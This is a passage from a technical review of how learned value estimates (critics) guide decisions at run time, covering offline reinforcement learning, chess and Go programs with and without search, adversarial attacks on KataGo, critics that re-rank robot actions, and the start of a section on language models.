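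| Method | After offline training | After online practice |
|---|---|---|
| QPILOTS, several estimates of the finished action | 48 | 90 |
| QPILOTS, single estimate | 44 | 89 |
| QAM with a learned correction to its actions | 46 | 85 |
| Flow Q-learning | 36 | 82 |
| Best-of-32 with an IQL critic | 34 | 49 |

After offline training, guidance barely outperformed the best trained policy. Most of the later improvement came from practice, which gave both the critic and the policy new data. The final five-point lead could come from better actions or from the better data those actions produced.

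Another experiment in *QPILOTS* kept the policy frozen and trained a critic online on each task. The policy was π0.5, a pretrained robot model with about 3 billion parameters. In one task, a simulated arm had to pick up a tin of tomato sauce and put it in a tray.

| Method | Success, per cent | Time per decision, ms |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 19 | 113 |
| Best-of-5 | 36 | 127 |
| Best-of-10 | 41 | 137 |
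| Best-of-20 | 46 | 158 |
| QPILOTS, single estimate | 83 | 114 |
| QPILOTS, several estimates | 89 | 240 |

Best-of-N was still improving at 20 candidates, although each doubling added only four or five points. One possible reason it did not decline is that the critic kept learning from the agent's own attempts. Guidance was more successful, and its simpler form was faster than best-of-5. But each method collected its own data and trained its own critic, so the table doesn't compare different uses of one critic. Across six tasks, the simpler form averaged 76 per cent, against 72 for the version with several estimates and 26 for π0.5 alone.

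### Retraining on relevant stored data

In Bagatella and colleagues' method, the agent briefly retrains its policy during a run. It trains on stretches of recorded experience that begin near its current state and that a fixed critic rates as useful for reaching its goal.

To check that the gain came from relevant data and not just from more training, Bagatella and colleagues varied how the training data was selected in two mazes. Further training on random data had no effect, because the policy had already finished learning from the dataset as a whole. Data that began near the current state but did not lead to the goal helped slightly, as did data that led to the goal from elsewhere. Only data that met both conditions produced a large gain.

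The critic was sometimes unnecessary, because when the dataset contained complete demonstrations, the agent could score each stretch by its recorded rewards. In the simplest maze, this raised a cloned policy's success rate from 5 to 76 per cent, compared with 78 per cent when the agent used the critic. The cloned policy had trained on these demonstrations but had not learned how to use them for this goal, so much of the improvement did not depend on how well action values generalise.

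More frequent retraining helped, but with diminishing returns. In the simplest maze, success stopped rising once the agent retrained every 200 steps. In a harder maze with a four-legged robot, the agent had to retrain more often because the value estimates used for selection were inaccurate over more than about 200 steps. Bagatella and colleagues also trained larger policies that used the same computation per run, but these brought no significant improvement. With a lot of retraining, the agent averaged a little over 10 decisions per second, compared with about 190 for the original policy.

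### Planning inside a learned model

Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* that the next state and reward should be easier to learn than action values, because they depend only on the current state and action, while action values also depend on everything that follows.

They trained a policy and a critic with ReBRAC, the offline method that Oren and colleagues also used, and then trained models of the next state and the reward on the same data. Before each action, the agent uses the models to simulate many short runs from its current state. It adds up the predicted rewards and the critic's value for the last state, and updates its policy's weights along the gradient of this total. It then takes one real action and repeats this from the next state. The models and the critic stay fixed, but the changes to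 the policy carry over to later steps.

On 15 datasets for simulated walking and running robots, this raised the average score from 93.9 to 98.5, where 100 is expert level. On six datasets for a four-legged robot in mazes, the average rose from 77.6 to 85.1. The largest gain among these six was from 51 to 66 in a big maze, but results varied so much between the ten training runs that this difference is uncertain.

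The main comparison is with a policy that receives no updates, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from further training on the critic's values. Deb and colleagues' method also did better than one that uses a learned model to optimise a sequence of actions without changing the policy.

Most of the gain came from a single update that used runs imagined five or ten steps ahead, and increasing the number of imagined runs from 512 to 4,096 made almost no difference. More or larger updates helped a two-legged walker but could harm a one-legged hopper, whose run ends if it falls. Deb and colleagues attribute the harm to errors in the model and the critic, which larger updates can amplify.

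The method is also slow. With the hopper, the original policy chose an action in 0.4 milliseconds, while the full method took 48 milliseconds to look one step ahead and 195 to look five steps ahead. A faster model that predicts the next state in a single pass kept much of the gain, raising the average on the 15 datasets from 94.9 to 97.9.

### Starting from a better policy

If the original policy has already learned most of what it can from the critic or the data, there should be less to gain at decision time. Bagatella and colleagues applied their method to three policies on seven datasets. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

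| Original policy | Without retraining | With retraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 22 | 56 | 34 |
| IQL | 39 | 61 | 22 |
| SAW, which builds planning with subgoals into the policy | 87 | 91 | 4 |

Better original policies gained less from retraining. SAW without retraining also did far better than either of the other policies did with it. The smaller gain is partly a ceiling effect, since SAW already succeeded almost every time in several mazes. But retraining also did not help in a task where an arm had to move a cube, even though SAW succeeded only 73 per cent of the time.

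Deb and colleagues found a similar pattern. On data from the whole training history of a partly trained agent, the original policy averaged 76 and planning added 11 points. On expert data, the original policy averaged 107 and planning added 2.

A policy trained on the critic's values can still benefit from using the critic again at decision time. *Decoupling Policy Extraction* tests this in the puzzle with two flow policies, one trained on the IQL critic's values and the other trained only by cloning. The table gives success rates in per cent.

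| Candidates | Policy trained on the critic | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 32 |
| 4 | 72 | 64 |
| 8 | 65 | 76 |
| 16 | 69 | 78 |
| 32 | 66 | 76 |

With a single candidate, training on the critic raised the score by 32 points. Choosing among four candidates added another 40, so the trained policy had achieved only part of the improvement available from the critic. With eight or more candidates, the cloned policy did better than the trained one. It may produce a wider range of actions close to the data, while the trained policy has already moved towards actions whose values the critic may overestimate. This advantage is only about ten points and results vary between runs, so it is less certain than the gain from choosing among candidates.

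Across all 30 tasks, best-of-N with the IQL critic averaged 68 per cent, while the policy trained on that critic averaged 48 per cent without choosing among candidates. But in both mazes, a policy trained with contrastive reinforcement learning did better, reaching 88 and 69 per cent, compared with at most 49 and 61 per cent for a cloned policy with best-of-N. That method also learned its values differently, so either the critic or the policy could explain its lead. It almost always failed in the puzzle.

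Some of the advantage of decision-time methods may come from the difficulty of training flow and diffusion policies on a critic, which often requires backpropagating through every denoising step. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (Nguyen and Yoo, 2025) avoids this with a policy that learns the average velocity from noise to action, so it can produce an action in one step. This policy outperformed an earlier multi-step diffusion method on a standard set of offline tasks. As training methods improve, decision-time methods will be compared against stronger policies.

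### How new the test situations were

Almost all of these experiments test agents in the environments where their data came from. An agent may reach unseen states during a run, but none of the main results separates decisions in those states from decisions in familiar ones, so an improvement could come entirely from states that the data cover well.

Some of Bagatella and colleagues' maze datasets contain no complete route from the test's starting position to its goal. These are somewhat harder because the agent has to combine parts of different runs. Retraining raised the IQL policy's success by an average of 33 points on these datasets, compared with 18 on those with complete routes. The other two policies also improved more on the datasets without complete routes. However, the maze was the same as in training, and the method depends on finding recorded data near the agent's current state.

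The tasks for π0.5 were new in a different sense. The researchers did not train the policy on them during the experiment, but they did train the critic on each task for up to 500,000 steps before the final evaluation. The results show that a critic trained on a new task can improve an existing policy on that task. Testing whether a critic can do the same on levels or tasks absent from its own training would require training it on one set and testing its choices on another.

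## Board games: learned values with and without search

Chess and Go give a cleaner test of learned values than robot experiments, which rarely show how many of an agent's decisions come in unfamiliar states. Almost every middlegame position is new, the rules provide a perfect model, and researchers can switch search on or off without changing the network. They measure playing strength in Elo points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75 per cent, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91 per cent.

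### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested how well a network can play chess if it only estimates action values and plays the move with the highest value. They collected the positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, with 50 milliseconds of search per move. This gave 15.3 billion labelled moves in about 530 million positions, and would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing.

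The largest network has 270 million parameters. Given a position and a move, it outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chance, and the agent plays the move with the highest average winning chance. The network learns directly from Stockfish's labels, so it avoids the errors that temporal-difference learning passes from one state to another.

The test positions came from 1,000 games played a month later. Of these positions, 14.7 per cent also appeared in the training set, mostly from the opening. The rest were new positions from human games. When the network plays, it can also reach positions that human players would avoid.

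The network solved 95 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles by finding every move of the solution. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level on that site. In a tournament against other programs it was rated 2,299, compared with 2,711 for Stockfish at the 50 milliseconds per move used to produce its training labels. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that one tactical blunder per game could explain most of its losses to programs, so an agent that ranks moves well in nearly every position can still lose because of one bad estimate.

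Broad coverage of positions in training made a large difference. Common openings make up much of any collection of games, so Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions and trained on each distinct position equally often. A small network trained this way solved 83 per cent of a set of puzzles, compared with 50 per cent when they sampled positions as often as they occur in real games.

The agent also needed two workarounds, one of them for repeated positions. The network's only input is the current board, so it can't detect when a move will repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The researchers checked for such moves and set their value to 50 per cent, but the agent still couldn't plan to avoid being forced into a repetition.

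The other problem was that the agent sometimes switched between plans in winning positions and failed to finish the game. Moves that are almost certain to win have nearly equal estimated values, even if one gives checkmate in three moves and another in five. When the agent's five best moves all had values above 99 per cent, the researchers had Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search, confirm this and choose among them.

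Fischer random chess, in which the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, was harder still. A network with 9 million parameters was rated 2,054 in ordinary chess but only 1,539 in this version. The rules of movement are almost the same, but the early positions are unlike anything in the training data.

### Action values, state values and cloned moves

Ruoss and colleagues also compared networks trained to predict three different things from Stockfish: the value of each move, the value of each position, or just the best move (behaviour cloning). The agent with position values used the rules to compute the position after each legal move, then chose the one that was worst for its opponent. The table gives results for small networks, with Elo ratings relative to the cloned policy.

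| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved, per cent | Elo, same number of games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83 | 492 | 252 |
| State values | 78 | 257 | 264 |
| Best move | 66 | 0 | 0 |

Each position supplies about 30 action values but only one state value and one best move. When the networks predicting each of these were all trained on 40 million examples, the action-value network no longer outperformed the state-value network. Both still beat behavioural cloning, which predicts the best move, by about 250 points.

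The learned values may have outperformed the cloned policy because their training labels contained more information, not because values generalise better than policies. The policy was trained only on the move Stockfish preferred, so its labels didn't show whether the second-best move was almost as good or lost the game. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training a policy on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap.

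A more recent network supports this suspicion. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on self-play games from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The policy learns to predict how often the search visited each move, and the value output learns to predict who won, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains for a related Leela network. The table compares the new network with DeepMind's when neither used a tree search.

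| Agent | Elo | Computation per move, billions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, most probable move | 2,374 | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, best value after one move | 2,466 | 152 |
| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network | 2,299 | 427 |

The Chessformer policy beat DeepMind's action values with less than 2 per cent of the computation. Chessformer's architecture was also better suited to chess, so the richer labels may explain only part of the lead. Choosing Chessformer's moves by value was 92 points better than following its policy, but took 20 times the computation because the network had to evaluate the position after every legal move.

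Ratings from different tests can't be compared directly. DeepMind's largest network was rated 2,299 against programs and 2,895 against humans, and *CHSM8* (2026) puts it at 2,505 in games against Stockfish. In the same tests, DeepMind's network with half as many parameters rated higher, at 2,584. *Beyond Search-Imitation* avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because their ratings come from fast online games or matches between programs, and none has a rating from slow games.

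### The same network with search

AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested its trained network with and without search. When the network played its most probable move without search, it was rated 3,055, slightly below the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of tree search per move, it was rated 5,185. The network's policy had been trained to predict the moves that search chose, but without search it was still more than 2,000 points weaker.

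This comparison doesn't show how much of the search's improvement comes from using learned values, which the policy alone ignores, and how much comes from looking several moves ahead. Ruoss and colleagues' chess tournament included an agent that used the values but looked only one move ahead.

| Program | Most probable move | Best value after one move | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
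| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Using the learned values to compare legal moves one step ahead added 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. Search added a further 478 and 440 points respectively, so most of the gain came from looking further ahead. In these tests, Leela took about 0.12 seconds per move with either method, although evaluating all the legal moves in parallel would have made the one-step method faster.

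The gap between play with and without search remains large in recent work. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a network rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, though the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. *CHSM8* reports that ChessLFM, another 2026 program, gained about 310 points from its own search but took 30 times as long per move. The strongest programs all search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, on a scale for computer programs.

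A better network also helps a program that searches. Replacing Leela's older network with Chessformer made the full engine over 100 points stronger at every time limit Monroe and colleagues tested.

Search is less useful when the learned values are poor. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) rated a policy at 1,075 and an agent with 100 search simulations at 1,186. In a second comparison, with stronger policies, the ratings were 1,467 and 1,469. The paper notes that tree search needs a robust value model. Its own method trains a network to predict future moves before choosing the next one, and it rated 542 points higher than the tree search in the first comparison. Some of the benefit of looking ahead can therefore be learned, at least when the alternative is a search with weak values.

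### What looking ahead corrects

Suppose a network gives a capture a 70 per cent chance of winning and a quiet move 60 per cent, but the capture allows the opponent to force checkmate in two moves. A greedy program plays the capture. A search follows the capture and the opponent's replies as far as the checkmate, where the rules give the result and no estimate is needed. As the search concentrates on the opponent's best reply, the value of the capture falls towards zero and the program plays the quiet move.

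Most searches stop before the game ends, but they replace the estimate for an unfamiliar position with estimates for later positions reached by legal moves. The later positions may be easier to judge, for example because a series of captures is over and one side is clearly ahead.

Averaging also helps if the errors are independent. If each estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of 100 such estimates is off by about one point. But if all 100 positions contain the same feature and the network misjudges it, the average is as wrong as a single estimate. The earlier lookahead bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error here, because it relies on discounting to shrink the critic's error, and these games normally have none.

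Forced checkmates show how a policy without search declines as the required lookahead grows. *Beyond Search-Imitation* tested the released Chessformer network on them.

| Moves to checkmate | Solved without search, per cent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 92.6 |
| 4 | 77.2 |
| 5 | 58.0 |

Longer mates are harder partly because the network has to get every move right. If the position after the first move of a five-move mate is about as hard as a typical four-move mate, the network finds that first move about 75 per cent of the time. A program that examined every line to the required depth would find all these mates from the rules alone.

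The policy can still greatly reduce the computation such a search needs. In 71 per cent of the puzzles it failed, the network ranked the correct move second. A search limited to the network's two highest-ranked moves would include the correct one in most of these cases, but would need accurate values or enough depth to select it.

More training without search brought much smaller gains. The network had learned from games played with search, so its own weaker play could lead to positions unlike the ones in those games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* fine-tuned it on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on four-move mates rose from 77 to about 81 per cent, but the best version gained only about 17 Elo points. Training only on puzzles, which are positions chosen because they contain a winning tactic, raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent but made the network 258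 Elo points weaker in full games.

### A language model that rates moves

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, combined action values and search in a single 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained only on text about games. Given a chess position, the model lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, again learned from Stockfish. It can also write out the position that follows a move, so a search can use it in place of the rules.

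About 10 per cent of the positions in the model's test games appeared in its training data, but between moves 20 and 50 almost none did. Without search, it was rated 2,923, about the same as DeepMind's earlier network in that tournament. It also predicted the next position correctly 99.6 per cent of the time on randomly generated boards that never occur in normal play.

The model predicts a distribution of winning chances for each move. Ranking moves by the average of this distribution gave the rating of 2,923, while ranking them by the most likely range gave 2,875. In a nearly equal position, a draw may be the most likely result of many moves, and only the average shows which of them offers better winning chances.

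In *external search*, a program outside the model runs a tree search and calls the model at each new position. The model has no separate policy, so the program converts the model's highest action values into move probabilities and adds a small probability to every legal move. It uses the highest action value at each new position as that position's value.

| Simulations per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
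| 100 | 2,988 |
| 250 | 3,088 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 50 points. The total gain of 286 points is far smaller than AlphaGo Zero's, probably in part because the model already compares action values when it plays without search. Schultz and colleagues based the scale on Stockfish's ratings in fast games, but their model is too slow to play at that speed when it uses search.

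Search with 2,000 simulations also helped in Fischer random chess, adding 324 points, compared with 340 in ordinary chess on the same tournament scale. The training data included Fischer random games, so this did not test the model on a new kind of game. But a comparison with DeepMind's earlier network does show that wider training data can help. That network matched the language model in ordinary chess but was 70 points behind in Fischer random.

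In *internal search*, the model itself writes out a small tree of moves, positions and values as text before choosing a move, which Schultz and colleagues trained it to do. In one example, it initially gave its highest rating to a move that didn't win, then found the only winning move by searching one step further along its three top-rated lines. Playing strength rose as the model wrote larger trees, up to four moves wide and two deep.

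### Planning with MuZero's model

The language model learned the rules almost perfectly, but doing so is harder in many other environments. MuZero, which has to learn its own model, shows what can go wrong.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) varied how MuZero used its search in Atari games, continuous control, two puzzle-like games and 9 × 9 Go. Planning was most useful during training, when it produced better policy targets and better data. Shallow, simple searches did as well as more complex ones except in the tasks that needed the most reasoning. Planning alone was not enough for strong generalisation to new variations of an environment.

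*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) offers a reason. In two small control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, the learned model was most accurate for policies from the same stage of training, and models from early in training were inaccurate for later policies. Search is meant to improve on the current policy, but the model's evaluations become less reliable the further a plan departs from that policy. MuZero reduces this problem because its search favours actions to which the current policy assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for those.

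Chess and Go programs that search using the real rules avoid errors about which position follows a move, but they still depend on learned values wherever a line of search stops.

### Go positions chosen by an opponent

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program, and plays far above human level when it searches. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs specifically to beat it. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the adversary searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversaries took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

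The first adversary got KataGo to end the game while it was behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, but a simple rule against early passing stopped it. The second led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones. KataGo left the ring unprotected until the adversary could capture it, which decided the game. This adversary loses to human amateurs, so it wins only by exploiting KataGo's mistakes. Human experts have also learned to use this attack, and it works against other strong Go programs.

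KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against the improved versions. They also tried a stronger defence, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table covers both studies. "Visits" are the search simulations KataGo ran for each move, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that 64 are enough for superhuman play.

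| Version of KataGo | Type of attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the passing rule | Ring | No search | 100 |
| 2022, with the passing rule | Ring | 4,096 | 96 |
| 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72 |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring | 4,096 | 47 |
| December 2023, with more such training | New ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| December 2023, with more such training | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91 |
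| May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42 |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81 |

The first three rows show the effect of search most clearly, because they use the same adversary and the passing rule barely changed KataGo's strength. Search helped, but the adversary still won most games even when KataGo used ten million visits. The later rows involve different adversaries, so they don't isolate the effect of search. The "gift" attack works differently. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating positions.

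Search probably fails here because an endangered ring stays on the board through many future positions and the network overrates nearly all of them, so averaging their values doesn't remove the error. The policy may also give little probability to the moves that would save the ring, so the search seldom tries them. The search can detect the mistake only in lines that reach the capture, and by the time it finds one, it may be too late for the ring to escape.

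KataGo didn't learn a general defence from training on examples of the attack. In the nine-round experiment, each new version usually beat all the earlier adversaries if it had at least 16 visits per move. The final version still lost to a new adversary trained with less than 5 per cent as much computation. To a human, the new rings looked only slightly different and were no harder to defend against. The ring attack also still worked when Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer. They suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups of stones that works in its own games but fails for rings.

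Most positions in an ordinary game of Go are new to KataGo, and it plays them better than any human. But accuracy on typical new positions doesn't imply accuracy on positions that someone has deliberately chosen. If a value function were badly wrong in one position out of a million, a test on random positions would probably miss it, but an opponent who could steer the game to that position might win every time.

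Overestimation is a milder form of this problem, in which the agent's own search for the highest value picks out the critic's errors.

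## Robots and language models

A Go program encounters new positions, but always with the same stones and rules. A household robot may encounter objects of any shape in any light, and a language model may receive a question nobody has asked before. No dataset can cover all these cases, so a critic for a robot or a language model has to rate actions in states unlike those it learned from.

### Grasping unfamiliar objects

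*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) was an early success. It trained a critic on more than 580,000 grasp attempts, which seven robot arms made over several weeks with about 1,000 different objects. The state was a camera image plus the gripper's height and whether it was open. An action could move or turn the gripper, open or close it, or end the attempt. The reward was 1 if the arm was holding an object above a certain height at the end, with a penalty of 0.05 for each step before that.

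The arms chose actions by search rather than with a trained policy. The system drew 64 random actions, rated them with the critic, fitted a bell curve to the best six and drew 64 more from that curve. It used the same search to find the maximum in the Q-learning target. To limit overestimation, the target used the lower of two estimates from older copies of the critic.

A critic trained only on stored data already beat strong earlier methods at grasping. The robot arms then practised with the latest critic. This practice let the critic correct its values for actions it had overrated, and raised success to 96 per cent of grasps on objects absent from training. Only the objects were new, because the task and the type of robot stayed the same. The experiment doesn't show whether a policy trained on the same data would have generalised as well.

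### Re-ranking the actions of a general robot policy

Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action (VLA) model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into commands. Engineers train these models mainly by behaviour cloning on demonstrations of many tasks. Most can produce different actions for the same input, so a critic can choose among several.

In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) trained one critic on about 175,000 recorded runs from two types of robot. The recordings had no rewards, so the researchers gave the last three steps of each run a reward of 0 and every earlier step −1. They trained the critic with calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), a conservative method that lowers the values of actions outside the data, but not below the value of a reference policy.

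They tested the critic on a real robot arm, using best-of-50 with Octo, a small general policy. The table gives success rates in per cent, with 40 trials per method in each scene.

| Scene | What was new | Octo alone | Octo with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Combination of objects | 23 | 35 |
| B | Combination of objects, table an inch lower | 33 | 63 |
| C | Combination of objects, tabletop | 18 | 35 |

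In total, successes rose from 29 to 53 out of 120, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Much of the gain came from better gripper timing. Octo tended to drop a mushroom before it reached the cloth, and the critic raised success on that task from 35 to 70 per cent. Nakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limited ability to handle completely new objects and instructions.

In a simulated task with an eggplant, the arm needed both networks. Octo alone succeeded 49 per cent of the time, and so did a robot that picked one of Octo's candidates at random. Using the critic to pick the candidate raised success to 84 per cent, but the robot always failed when the critic had to choose among random actions. The critic had learned something useful, but the policies trained alongside it also always failed because their simple form could not represent a gripper that is either fully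 open or fully closed.

The same task shows how more candidates can do harm. The table gives success rates in per cent for two critics.

| Candidates | IQL critic | Cal-QL critic |
|---|---|---|
| None (Octo alone) | 49 | 49 |
| 10 | 59 | 77 |
| 30 | 47 | 81 |
| 50 | 42 | 84 |
| 100 | 35 | 63 |

With 30 or more candidates, the robot performed worse with the IQL critic than without a critic. Cal-QL's pessimism only delayed the decline. In a second task, picking up a can, neither critic's results changed much between 10 and 100 candidates, so a number of candidates that is safe in one task may be too high in another.

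### Learning from the robot's own failures

Demonstrations contain few failures, so they give a critic little evidence about what goes wrong. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead let the VLA model π0.5 attempt each task and recorded whether it succeeded. They trained a small critic to predict the probability of success if the robot carries out a given action and π0.5 makes all later decisions. This probability is π0.5's action value, with a reward of 1 for success and no discounting. Each action's training label is whether its run succeeded, so an error in one estimate doesn't spread to others as it does in temporal-difference learning.

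A real robot arm then compared only two candidate sequences of eight commands at a time. The table gives each method's success rate on each task, in per cent over 50 trials.

| Task | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Put a soft toy on a plate | 64 | 94 |
| Take a cube out of a drawer and close it | 38 | 52 |
| Put a strawberry in a closet and close the door | 32 | 56 |

Across the three tasks, successes rose from 67 to 101 out of 150. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 8,000 experiments, although the improvement on the drawer task could be due to chance. Each task had its own critic, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to new tasks.

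The gain was smaller in simulation, where π0.5 already succeeded 79 per cent of the time. The critic raised this to 82 per cent over 600 runs, a difference that could be partly due to chance. Hsieh and colleagues also asked two large general-purpose models, GPT-5 and GPT-6, to choose between the candidates. Neither did better than the small critic, and a typical decision took 28 seconds with GPT-5, 7 seconds with GPT-6 and 0.7 seconds with the critic.

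*DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also learns from success and failure, but gives some decisions more weight. While an arm carries a block, the policy's candidate actions are nearly identical, so the choice hardly matters. Just before a grasp, they differ more, and one may miss the block. *DiVeR* measures how widely the candidates vary in each state and multiplies that state's training loss by exp(βu), where u is how many standard deviations the variation is above the run's average. With β = 1, a state two standard deviations above average counts about seven times as much as an average one.

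On four real-robot tasks with 24 runs each, π0.5 alone succeeded in 56 of 96 runs. Choosing among 16 candidates raised this to 63 with equal weights and 69 with DiVeR's weights. The six-run difference is too small to show that DiVeR's weights helped on the real robot, but they added three to four percentage points in a larger simulated test.

In another simulated test, success with an older policy rose steadily from 84 per cent with 4 candidates to 89 per cent with 32, without the decline seen with the eggplant. One likely reason is that DiVeR's critic was trained on data from the same policy that proposed the candidates, so the data included both successes and failures of similar actions. Nakamoto and colleagues trained their critic on demonstrations, then used it to rate the actions of a policy that had produced none of its training data.

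DiVeR also trained critics on one category of simulated task, such as opening and closing things, and used them on held-out tasks from that category and others. It reports that the critics transferred well. This is closer to a test of new tasks than QGF's simulated experiments, where the critic had trained on data from the test environments.

### Scores that do not predict reward

Other learned scores measure something simpler than future reward. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) drew pairs of actions from a policy for recorded states and labelled the one closer to the demonstrator's action as better. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on 20 million such comparisons.

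They tested it on four real tasks that involved unseen instructions, objects, shapes or distractions. OpenVLA, the original policy, succeeded in 14 of 40 trials on its own, 24 with RoboMonkey and 12 with Nakamoto and colleagues' critic. In one task, OpenVLA never succeeded because it could not tell a banana from a yellow basket. RoboMonkey's scorer may have handled new objects better because it is nearly 300 times the size of the other critic and started from a model already trained on images and language. A wider range of robot demonstrations is a less likely explanation, because the two scorers shared much of their robot data.

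*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CoVer-VLA, a system that scores how well an action matches the instruction. The robot rewords its instruction in eight ways, samples five actions for each version and uses the scores to choose one action. In simulated scenes with distracting objects and awkwardly worded instructions, this raised the policy's success rate from about 30 to 61 per cent. A random rewording without the scorer gave 29 per cent, so the choice of wording and action mattered. On two real tasks, CoVer-VLA beat a policy trained on reworded instructions by 30 and 60 percentage points.

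The following table compares the real-robot studies that tested an existing policy with and without a learned score.

| Study | What the score predicts | Trials per method | Success without it, per cent | Success with it, per cent | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamoto and colleagues | Future reward | 120 | 24 | 44 | Object combinations, table height, tabletop |
| RoboMonkey | Closeness to a demonstrator's action | 40 | 35 | 60 | Instructions, objects, shapes |
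| Hsieh and colleagues | Probability of success | 150 | 45 | 67 | No new tasks |
| DiVeR | Probability of success | 96 | 58 | 72 | No new tasks |

DiVeR's critic learns how much more common an action is in successful runs than in failed ones, which ranks actions in the same order as their probability of success.

Some systems score a predicted outcome instead of an action, so a poor prediction can make the score unreliable. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a language model proposes plans for moving blocks, a learned model predicts what each plan would lead to, and a critic accepts or rejects the prediction. With a weaker prediction model, accepted plans succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for plans the robot carried out without approval. In 42 real scenes, the critic ranked a correct plan first 71 per cent of the time with the better prediction model and 24 per cent with the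 weaker one.

### Whether a critic needs a head start

Engineers often train a policy on demonstrations and then let it improve through practice. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to train the critic on the demonstrations as well, using six simulated tasks for a robot arm. Every agent started with the same policy, but some had a pretrained critic and others a randomly initialised one. Pretraining the critic gave little or no benefit, and in several tasks it slowed learning. Where it helped at first, the advantage disappeared with practice.

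Dong and colleagues think this happens because the pretrained critic learns the values of the original policy, while practice requires the values of a much better one. The exit in the corridor example shows how these two sets of values can rank actions differently. They tried three ways to push the critic towards the better policy's values before practice began, but none helped.

A second problem is that one policy tends to produce very similar actions in each state. The critic can then fit its data by learning how good the state is and ignoring the action. To make the data more varied, the researchers trained several policies on the same demonstrations and let each attempt the task before the main practice. This improved performance by an average of 26 per cent over ordinary pretraining. Using more policies generally improved results even when the total number of attempts was fixed, so the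 variety of the data mattered as well as the amount.

The result is compatible with the real-robot studies, where an unchanged policy used the critic immediately. A critic can improve the next action and still give no lasting advantage once the agent has collected its own data.

### States and actions in text

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Researchers define its states and actions at several scales:

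| Scale | State | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The prompt and the text so far | The next token |
| Reasoning step | The problem and the steps so far | The next sentence, line or paragraph |
| Agent's turn | The task, earlier turns and the current screen or output | A click, a command or a message |

For tokens and reasoning steps, the next state is simply the old text with the new piece added. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the value of an action therefore equals the value of the text that includes it:

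Q(text, next step) = V(text + next step)

A network that estimates state values can compare possible next steps without a separate action-value function or a learned model of the environment. It can't do this for an agent's turn, because a website or a person determines what happens next.

Another advantage of text over robotics is that a computer can return to any point in a solution and continue from there any number of times. If a model has written half of a proof and finishes it correctly in six of nine attempts, the estimated value of the half-finished proof is 0.67. The typical error with nine attempts is about 0.16, but the estimate is unbiased however unfamiliar the problem is.

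### Ranking the steps of a solution

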